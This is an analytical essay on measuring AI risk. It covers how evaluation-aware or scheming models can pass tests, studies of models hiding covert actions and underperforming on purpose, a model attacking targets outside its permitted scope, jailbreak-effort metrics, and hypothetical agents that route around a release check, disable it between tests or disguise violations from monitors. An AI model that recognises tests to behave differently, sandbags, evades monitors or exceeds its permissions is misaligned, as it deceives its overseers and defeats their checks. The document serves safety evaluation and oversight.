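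Whether the agent recognises a test matters when the test depends on the agent showing how it would behave. It made no difference to the release check's miss rate of 0.02, because that figure came from errors that engineers planted.

### Tests that deceptive systems also pass

Bayes' rule makes the same point in terms of belief:

odds of deception after a pass = odds before × P(pass if deceptive) / P(pass if honest)

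If honest and deceptive systems pass equally often, the fraction is 1 and a pass shouldn't change anyone's mind.

Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. An honest model would pass all of 100 tests, and a deceptive one would misbehave in 5% of the situations it believes are real. If the deceptive model recognises none of the tests, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing them all, and a clean record should reduce the manager's suspicion to less than 0.1%. If it recognises 90 of them, it has a 60% chance of passing them all, and the suspicion should fall only to about 6%. If it recognises 99, the suspicion should fall only to about 9.5%.

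A pass can count slightly against a system. Suppose honest models fail a test 10% of the time by mistake, while deceptive ones are careful enough to fail only 1% of the time. If the manager initially put the chance that the system is deceptive at 10%, a pass raises it to nearly 11%.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that "honeypots", situations in which a system could apparently do harm unnoticed, can show that a system is misaligned but can never provide robust evidence that it is aligned. The second claim is too strong if the system can't recognise the honeypots, as the manager's first case shows, but about right if it recognises nearly all of them.

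### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have already dealt with a product that recognised its tests. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software designed to cheat on federal emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, or up to nine times for models with a larger engine.

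For the official test, r was close to 1. Repeating that test would have lengthened the record without revealing anything about emissions on the road. EPA accused the company in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would add screening for such "defeat devices" to its checks on manufacturers.

The Volkswagen case differs from AI in some ways. People at Volkswagen deliberately installed the software, whereas an AI system might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. The cars also misbehaved constantly on ordinary drives, so an instrument on board could detect it. An AI system that misbehaves once in 10,000 real tasks is much harder to catch by watching real use. By the time the company introduces the new test, the system may also have learned to recognise it.

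### How well AI systems recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues made an early systematic measurement of it in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), they asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests and which from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

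Li and colleagues found that a set of questions that works well for one model can work badly for another, lowering the score by up to 0.08, so their benchmark picks the best questions for each model. The transcripts also affect the result, because every model they tested rated conversations written by one Claude model as more lifelike than those written by other models. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on 746 transcripts, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

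These scores measure what a model can do when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

A system with an AUROC of 0.89 could still have an r of 0.99 if it treated everything as a test unless it was very sure that the situation was real. If the scores for tests and for real work follow bell curves of equal width, such a system could mistake only 1% of tests for real while recognising about 28% of real situations. After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour would be 0.1 in the real situations it recognised and 0.028 over all real use, which is 28 times the apparent bound from the tests. For a system with an AUROC of 0.76, the bound over all real use would be about nine times the apparent one. This is a worst case, since the system would have to set such a threshold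 and keep to it.

Researchers can also check whether a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in six settings shortly before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning level. At the maximum reasoning level, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

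If the model had recognised only the tests it mentioned, this would not be very serious, since an r of 0.5 only doubles the bound. Awareness that never appears in the text is a bigger worry. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and says the model doesn't always verbalise it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six open-weight models it examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones by the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it.

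Models can develop this awareness without being trained to. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports an example from o3, an earlier OpenAI model. During a stretch of training meant only to make o3 more capable, the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models to reason about rules against covert action before they acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that o3's rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers couldn't rule out that part of the fall occurred because the model had become better at recognising tests.

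*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed the rate of covert actions, so awareness had some effect. If the trained model recognised 90% of the tests and behaved well in all of those, a rate of 0.4% across all tests would mean 4% in situations it took to be real. That would still be an improvement on 13%, but by a factor of about three, compared with more than thirty in the tests.

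OpenAI's later work on o3 has the same difficulty. In one scenario, where a model under pressure may falsify a log, o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at the end of capability training to 0.7% at release. Reasoning about grading or oversight also fell, from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop mentioning the graders.

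A more direct test is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes trying this on a task where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often cheats. Adding one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the effect on Fable 5.2 is large, and a finding that models ignore such cues may not hold for the next version.

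Recognising a test can also make a system look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

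Success depended heavily on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because it treated the warnings as a trick. The researchers caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly.

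A model may also misbehave because it thinks its environment is simulated. The OpenAI system card describes simulated cybersecurity exercises in which AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI doesn't know how much this affected its behaviour. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake. But AISI adds that other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

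Several studies have found little or no effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison in which the rate of complying with requests changed by more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of models with public weights and found at most small effects on their answers. These results are good evidence that a model can recognise a test without acting on it. They are weaker evidence about the strongest models, which Knecht and colleagues did not study, and about awareness that a model never writes down.

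When testing Astra, OpenAI planted a second, forbidden way to get the answer in some very hard hacking tasks. Astra never tried to use it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the set-up was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs. That is a fair reason to discount the result. But according to OpenAI, Astra mostly wondered whether the task was meant to be impossible, whereas Sol also reasoned about the trap itself. If Sol could suspect a trap and still try the forbidden method so often, recognising the test doesn't by itself explain why Astra never tried it.

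An analyst therefore can't apply a standard correction for awareness, because the effect of awareness varies in size and direction across models. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment, given how often the model mentioned being tested and how little time Apollo had. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess alignment for this reason. A company that has to decide anyway can calculate the bound for several values of r and find the value at which its plan stops being acceptable. If the plan is unacceptable once r exceeds 0.5, the tests can't support it.

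### Rating barriers by the effort to defeat them

Hostile users cause a different problem with miss rates, because they can keep trying. Suppose a company has shown that its filter's miss rate is no higher than 0.001, which takes 3,000 clean trials. If the rate is exactly 0.001, a user who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Making that many attempts takes little work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI testers using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a system that had refused them, until the system gave a recipe for a lethal mixture.

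The attempts aren't independent either, because attackers learn from their failures. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of someone guessing passwords without repeating any. With 1,000 possible passwords, the first guess has a 0.001 chance of success. After 900 wrong guesses, the next has a 0.01 chance, and after 999 the attacker knows the password. As the defender's run of successful defences grew, the 3/n rule would give a lower and lower miss rate, even though each new guess was more likely to succeed than the last.

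Littlewood and colleagues point out that a machine's reliability always refers to some pattern of use, which engineers can usually treat as fixed. Security never has a fixed pattern of use, because attackers abandon methods that don't work and invent ones nobody had thought of.

They propose measuring the effort an attacker spends instead. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the strength of a barrier is

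R(e) = P(E > e)

the probability that it withstands an effort of e. Effort can include money, time, skill and practice on another system. It also covers a bribe, which takes hardly any time but is more likely to work the larger it is. An analyst who wants breaches per year then needs a separate estimate of how much effort attackers will make each year. Keeping the two apart is sensible, because a quiet year may only mean that nobody tried very hard.

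AISI has used this kind of measure for AI safeguards. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets a system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in another released six months later. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail test would not have shown that the later system was much harder to misuse.

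AISI also found that the same system could be well defended against biological misuse and poorly defended against other requests. The Star reports that AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models and finds that the estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold. For the two strongest models, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000.

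A company can compare such a figure with the resources of the attackers it wants to withstand, much as a nuclear plant operator uses a design basis threat. Fourteen thousand dollars would deter a casual attacker but not a state. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, however, the next user pays almost nothing, and AISI's 10-minute attack relied on a weakness that was already public. Seven hours is how long one expert team took, so it isn't a minimum, and a cheap AI agent may soon be able to do the same work unattended.

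Defences that do well in tests with a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them. Researchers in AI control test safeguards on the assumption that the AI system itself is trying to defeat them.

### More realistic tests

The most obvious remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to recognise. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its staff had given to coding agents, kept the conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra write that turn. Another AI model imitated the software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting data without approval, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

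The simulation was good but not perfect. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI compared only the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but only about awareness the models put into words.

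According to Infobae, however, OpenAI has warned that a setting that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because stronger models notice inconsistencies in the simulated tools. Replaying past work also covers only the opportunities that work contained. If no agent has yet had the chance to steal the company's model, replaying 54,000 old tasks won't show what an agent would do with that chance. The company would have to stage it, and a capable system is likely to notice the staging.

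A company can also work from the other end and make real use look more like a test. Suppose the agent mistakes a share s of real situations for tests and behaves well in them. The bound on its misbehaviour over all real use is then

3(1 − s)/(n(1 − r))

With r at 0.99 and s at 0.9, 3,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The company could raise s by mixing staged tasks into ordinary work, but this makes the agent behave well only while it is unsure whether a task is staged. OpenAI warns that a model whose good behaviour depends on believing it is monitored may misbehave if it wrongly concludes that it isn't.

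### Testing capability instead of behaviour

If a system can't carry out a harmful act, it doesn't matter whether it would choose to. A company can therefore test what the system can do when it tries its best, rather than what it does when tempted. Awareness of being tested has so far interfered less with these capability tests than with alignment tests. During o3's capability training, OpenAI found that mentions of alignment testing rose in alignment tests but stayed at zero in capability tests.

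A capability test establishes only a lower bound on what a system can do, as Barnett and Thiergart explain. In one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain class of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Anyone relying on the first figure would have badly underestimated the model, even though it had not deceived them.

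Deception makes testing harder because a system can fail on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, could underperform in tests without alerting monitors designed to catch it. Barnett and Thiergart discuss training a model on the task to reveal its true ability. This can work if people have good examples to train it on, but it can't reveal an attack that no human has thought of.

This remedy also applies in fewer and fewer cases. OpenAI rates Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. A company can't argue that such a model is too weak to be dangerous with a computer, so it has to go back to assessing how the model behaves.

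### Inspecting internal states

The third approach is to identify a pattern of internal activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes the clearest demonstration, in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users.

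Anthropic has tried this on a model that nobody had trained to deceive. According to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misbehaviour and reduced mentions of testing. Suppressing other patterns, including random ones, had much smaller effects, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Even with the pattern suppressed, the model misbehaved less than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did without suppression. A company could reasonably use the misbehaviour rate measured under suppression, instead of the ordinary test result, in a barrier analysis.

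The higher rate should not be treated as an upper limit, because nobody knows whether suppressing one pattern removes all of a model's awareness or only the part that researchers have located. Hua and colleagues could check whether the method brought out their model's hidden second behaviour because they had put it there. With an ordinary model, evaluators have no known answer to check against. Outside evaluators often can't use the method at all, since it requires access to the model's internals. If a developer trains a model until the detector of test awareness no longer triggers, the model may learn to avoid the detector, which would leave r as high as before and remove the means of measuring it.

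## Using barrier indicators as evidence of safety

A company can't count catastrophes to find out whether its reassuring measurements predict fewer of them, because catastrophes are too rare. In the coding-agent example, a passive agent causes one harmful event in 48 years. Suppose tests of the release check are overdue in half of all years, and this doubles the risk in those years. The company would need records of about 70 events to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and collecting them would take more than 3,000 years.

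Safety engineers use the term "leading indicator" for a measurement that people take before any accident to see whether risk is rising. If accident statistics can't show that an indicator works, the case for it has to come from a causal model, and a barrier model can supply one. Suppose a relief valve sticks about once in 50 years, nobody can see that it has stuck, and inspectors test it once a year and repair it if necessary. The chance that it is stuck at any given moment is roughly

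failure rate × test interval / 2 = 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01

because a valve that sticks during the year stays stuck for about half a year on average. If the pressure rises dangerously once in ten years, the model predicts 0.001 explosions a year. If the inspectors fall behind and test the valve every two years, the prediction doubles.

Plant engineers can learn that overdue valve tests matter without waiting for an explosion. They need to know that valves stick, that tests find the stuck ones, and that a stuck valve can't relieve pressure, and they can check all three on a workbench.

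### Indicators in the oil and chemical industries

The American Petroleum Institute (API) has a standard for such indicators, Recommended Practice 754. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary*, the board recommended that API and the main oil workers' union lead the standard's development. The recommendation followed the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

Before the standard, some companies judged their plants by injury statistics, which mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls. Keim, testifying for API, cited the Baker panel's finding that excellent injury statistics don't indicate how well a company prevents leaks and explosions. In a barrier model, this is because protections against falls, such as handrails, aren't on any path to an explosion.

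The standard has four tiers. API (2024) gives the plant examples below, and the last column adapts them to the coding agent.

| Tier | What it counts | Example from a plant | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious incidents | A death, or fire damage above $100,000 | A change destroys customers' data |
| 2 | Lesser incidents | Fire damage above $2,500 | A harmful change goes live and engineers reverse it within minutes |
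| 3 | Challenges to the barriers that stop short of such harm | A demand on a safety system | The release check catches an error that the tests and the reviewer missed |
| 4 | Weaknesses in how the site manages safety | Late inspection of safety-critical equipment | An overdue test of the release check |

The damage figures come from the third edition. API (2026) adjusted them for inflation in the fourth edition, published in August. API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for public reporting. Companies must also have indicators in Tiers 3 and 4, but they define these themselves and use them internally, because sites differ too much to compare.

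AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* explains why the lower tiers can serve as warnings. Minor incidents tend to come before major ones, so a rise in minor incidents might mean that a major one is near. This inference is reasonable if both kinds of incident lie on the same path to harm, which is not true of slips and explosions.

Tier 3 is particularly useful for checking the model. The coding-agent model predicts that about one error a year gets past both the tests and the reviewer and reaches the release check. If the release check catches five in one year, the model is probably wrong, because the chance of five or more would be only about 0.3% if it were right. The company would learn this decades before it could expect its first harmful event.

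An industry with many sites can go further by testing its indicators against incidents. CCPS's training workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches staff to test individual Tier 3 and 4 indicators for their "leading value". Tier 1 and 2 incidents are common enough for such tests, although most are far smaller than the disasters the industry most wants to prevent.

### How an adaptive hazard spoils an indicator

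The release check's catches are informative only if the agent doesn't choose its route. An agent that sends every harmful change through the emergency route causes about one harmful event a year, and the release check catches nothing. A year without a catch wouldn't look suspicious, because a passive agent would also have no catches in 38% of years.

Alarm counts have a similar problem, because a fall in alarms can mean either that there were fewer violations or that the agent hid them better. Suppose an agent breaks a rule 50 times in a month and a monitor catches 80% of the violations, raising 40 alarms and missing ten violations. The next month, the monitor raises only 20 alarms. If the agent broke the rule half as often and the monitor still caught 80%, undetected violations halved to five. If the agent broke it just as often but hid it better, so that the monitor caught only 40%, undetected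 violations tripled to 30.

Training against the monitor makes this worse. Suppose developers train the agent until the monitor raises no alarms. If training eliminated all 40 of the monthly violations that the monitor used to catch, 10 of the original 50 remain. If it eliminated only half of those 40 and taught the agent to disguise the other half, 30 remain. The alarm count is zero in both cases, so the company can't use it to tell which one happened. The company could keep a second monitor out of the training and count that monitor's alarms. But if it rejects every version of the agent that sets off an alarm, it selects for agents that evade the second monitor too.

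Even the number of overdue tests loses some of its value as an indicator. An agent that can see the test schedule and has access to the release check could disable the check after each test and restore it before the next. The company would then have no overdue tests even though the check would almost never be working.

### Sorting indicators by what the hazard can influence

Before relying on an indicator, an analyst should ask whether the hazard can see or change it. The answer can differ between a hostile user and the AI system itself.

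| Indicator | Can the hazard influence it? | Passive hazard | Hostile user | Scheming AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm counts | Yes, by making fewer attempts or hiding them | Shows demand on the barriers, if detection is steady | Shows only the attempts that someone noticed | A rise is a warning, but a fall shows little |
| Test scores | Yes, if it can recognise the test | Predict performance on similar work | Show resistance to the attacks in the test | Good behaviour is weak evidence, and so is a low capability score |
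| Access lists | Only if it can change permissions or the list | Show what a mistake could reach | Show what someone who takes over the agent could reach | Show what the system could do, whatever its goals |
| Effort to defeat a barrier | Partly, by finding or sharing a cheaper method | Shows little, because the hazard isn't trying | Shows the cost to attackers like the testers | Shows less if the system is more able than the testers or knows more |
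| Unannounced planted faults | Only if it can recognise them | Show the current miss rate for similar faults | Show the miss rate for known attacks, not new ones | Show whether the barrier catches known kinds of harm |

A hazard can raise or lower alarm counts. A hostile user may set off hundreds of alarms so that tired reviewers overlook the one that matters. A company that treats every rise as a sign of more danger would be right in this case, but it might look in the wrong place.

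Of the barrier indicators, access lists depend least on how the system behaves. They show what is possible, not how likely it is. They are reassuring only if somebody has checked for indirect ways to gain access.

The effort testers needed to get past a barrier predicts the effort an outsider would need more reliably than the effort an AI system inside the company would need. If testers spent six hours working out how a filter operates, an agent that can read the filter's code may need only minutes.

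Planted faults test the barrier rather than the agent's good behaviour. The engineers should plant them without telling the reviewers, who might otherwise read more carefully that week, and make sure any fault the barriers miss can't go live. Planted faults can also help interpret the ambiguous alarm count. If the monitor still catches 80 of 100 planted violations, 20 alarms suggest about 25 real violations, five of them undetected. If it catches only 40, the same 20 alarms suggest about 50 real violations, 30 of them undetected.

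This works only if the planted violations resemble the real ones. If an agent finds a new way to disguise its violations, the monitor could catch only 40% of them while still catching 80% of the planted ones, which use older disguises. If the monitor is itself an AI system, it might also recognise the planted violations, report them, and let the agent's own violations through.

### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

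Recent AI risk models rely heavily on test scores. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* estimates the annual harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack.

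Analysts first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and rank its tasks by difficulty. For each of roughly five tasks of increasing difficulty, experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had an AI model that could solve that task but no harder ones. Their answers give a curve from benchmark score to probability. When a new model comes out, the analysts can read its risk off the curve.

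Like the overdue valve test, the benchmark score gets its meaning from a causal model. But engineers can measure how often valves stick, whereas the link from score to successful attack is mostly expert opinion. In a small check on that opinion, the paper's researchers secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. Planting faults is a sensible way to test the expert, but with only three of them, the expert's true miss rate could still be as high as 0.63.

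The method is vulnerable if a model deliberately underperforms. In an invented example, attackers make 100 attempts a year, each attempt has three steps, and each successful attempt costs $3 million.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole attack | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from the model's test score | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | $6 million |
| Probabilities from its true ability | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.126 | about $38 million |

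Each step's probability is too low by a factor of three at most, but together these errors make the estimate more than six times too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that underperformance, whether deliberate or due to weak testing, would be a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk, and that its probability would dominate every other parameter.

The paper also makes the simplifying assumption that alternative attack paths are independent when it calculates the chance that at least one succeeds. It notes that more people may attack when attacks are more likely to work, but it doesn't model this effect. If better AI triples both the chance of success and the number of attempts, the damage rises ninefold, while a model that holds the number of attempts fixed predicts only a threefold rise.

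These simplifications are reasonable for what the paper describes as a first version. Its detailed tests so far cover people who misuse AI for cyberattacks. The paper says the method should also work for loss of control, but nobody has tested it there, and a scheming system would be both the hazard and the source of the scores.

### Bayesian networks and feedback

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. In their phishing example, the nodes include the AI's command of language and the quality of the company's email filter, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

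When new evidence arrives about one node, a Bayesian network updates the others. An analyst can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. The network doesn't need a record of past catastrophes, because experts can describe the conditions that would lead to one and estimate their probabilities separately.

The approach handles shared causes better than simple multiplication does. For example, an analyst could add a node for "the model is hiding its ability" and draw arrows from it to every test score. Doubt about one score would then lower confidence in the others.

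Jackson, Raman and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees partly because a fault tree's static structure makes it hard to monitor adaptive AI systems. A Bayesian network is an improvement, but its probabilities are revised after somebody has observed a change in the attackers' behaviour. It may still have no arrow from the company's next defence to the attackers' next move, in which case it can't be used to anticipate how they will respond to that defence.

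In a standard Bayesian network, the arrows can't form a loop, but phishing involves one. A better filter blocks more emails, attackers rewrite their emails in response, and the company then has to improve the filter. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, acknowledges that the method can't represent such feedback directly.

An analyst can get around this by drawing a separate copy of each node for each month, with arrows running from January's filter to February's emails and on to March's filter. In the later paper, Jackson and colleagues say this is technically feasible but requires many more parameters. Large networks already need many, since a yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no causes needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. Monthly copies would also be far too infrequent for an AI agent that changes its approach within minutes.

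### What the workshop concluded

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Its co-authors include developers of both the scenario method and the Bayesian network method, so its criticisms of these methods can't be dismissed as rivalry. The criticisms are still expert judgements rather than measurements.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume that their parameters are independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling these links is laborious because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45. The workshop paper therefore recommends models with few parameters. That is good advice, provided the analyst doesn't drop a link just because it is hard to estimate.

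Participants also worried about evaluation awareness, benchmark gaming and under-reporting. The problem extends to expert estimates, because the scenario method and some related studies save time by using AI models in place of human experts to supply probabilities. Jackson and colleagues call this circular, because the same kind of system is both making the measurement and being measured, and more capable models may understand what the estimates are for. A company could limit the damage by using AI estimates to find disagreements for human experts to examine, but not as the only source of a number in a safety argument.

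Validation is the hardest of these problems. Analysts can't check a model of catastrophe against outcomes, since the purpose of the model is to prevent them. One suggestion in the workshop paper is to validate parts of the model instead. For example, a trial can measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers with one step of an attack, and analysts can compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. They can also vary each input to find where an error would change the model's output most, though this doesn't show whether any input is wrong.

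The paper also recommends building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them. If their estimates of total risk differ but the same defence comes out best in each, the company can still choose a defence. This agreement is less reassuring if every model takes its inputs from the same benchmark, since one misleading score could make them all wrong.

Many current methods cover only some of the possible scenarios, so according to the workshop paper, they may give only a lower bound on risk. A safety claim needs an upper bound. If a company has shown only that the risk is at least one event in 50 years, the actual risk could be higher.

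### Writing a claim that can fail

Companies increasingly present such evidence in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk models should inform safety cases and that neither can replace the other. A safety case isn't meant to cover every scenario, and a risk model doesn't include an argument for using the system.

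Confidence in a safety case falls quickly as the number of claims it depends on grows. If it depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. A company should therefore be clear about which claims its numbers depend on.

In an adaptive setting, a good claim names the assumed adversary, what it can see and do, which numbers depend on those assumptions, and what observation would void the argument. The coding agent can illustrate the difference this makes. A misleading version might read:

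> Every ordinary change passes through three barriers, which together miss one error in 10,000. With emergency changes included, we expect one harmful event in 48 years. The agent behaved correctly in all 3,000 staged tasks, and alarms have halved since January.

Each of these statements could be true, but the claim leaves out that the estimate depends on how the agent chooses its route, that the agent may have recognised the staged tasks, and that the number of alarms can fall because of better concealment. Readers also can't tell from the claim when the estimate has stopped applying.

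An honest version takes longer:

> We assume the agent may choose its route to avoid checks but does not design errors to fool them. It can read the code and the tests, retry rejected work and mark changes as urgent. It cannot edit the tests, approve changes or alter the logs. If the agent does not choose its route, we expect one harmful event in 48 years. If it sends every harmful change by the emergency route, we expect one a year. Both estimates use miss rates for ordinary errors, so harmful events will be more frequent if the agent learns which errors our barriers miss. We do not know how likely the agent is to adapt, so we ask for approval on the basis of one event a year. This argument is void if the agent gains a new permission, if ten or more changes take the emergency route in one month, if the release check misses four or more of 50 planted errors, if we find an error designed to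 fool a barrier, or if we replace the model.

The honest version is less impressive but more useful, because a manager who reads it may well refuse approval or close the emergency route, which would reduce the second figure from one event a year to 0.020.

The company should set each limit by working out how the hazard would change what is observed. Suppose it makes 20,000 changes a year, of which about 20 take the emergency route. If the agent sent all 200 harmful changes that way, emergency changes would rise to about 220 a year, or 18 a month. They would then have about a 99% chance of reaching the limit of ten in the first month. At the normal rate of fewer than two a month, they would hardly ever reach it unless emergencies came in clusters.

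An agent that knows the limit can usually stay below it. If it sends four harmful changes a month by the emergency route, it causes about 0.26 events a year, roughly 12 times the passive estimate, with only about an 8% chance of reaching the limit that year. The company should therefore keep the limit where the agent can't read it, and should also ask whether it could accept 0.26 events a year if the limit leaked.

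Someone also needs to be responsible for the list of voiding observations. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and the confidence in it, and revising the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, as well as on fixed dates. For the coding agent, someone has to be responsible for counting the emergency changes each month and have the authority to withdraw approval.

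### What the law asks for

Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories with the most advanced models to carry out systemic risk modelling using "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code doesn't define these methods, and experts don't agree on what they are. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk management standards for AI date from before today's general-purpose systems, so developers can't look up the answer there.

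According to the workshop paper, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish their risk assessments and their plans to reduce the risks. According to the paper, SB 53 and the EU's rules both leave most details of the method undefined. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

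Incident reports, like API's Tier 1 and 2 indicators, are valuable but come after something has gone wrong. A system that conceals its actions can also reduce the number of reports without reducing the harm.

A requirement to use the state of the art leaves open whether a developer must name an adversary or say what would invalidate its estimate. Regulators could settle this by publishing guidance that includes both in the state of the art. They wouldn't have to wait for agreement on fault trees, benchmarks or Bayesian networks, because a developer can state its assumptions whichever method it uses.

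Someone outside the company should then check the claim. Workshop participants suggested that developers build the basic risk model and that independent evaluators challenge it with their own information. They also warned against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it sells other services. For the coding agent, an outside evaluator could choose which errors to plant and when, without telling the reviewers or the agent.
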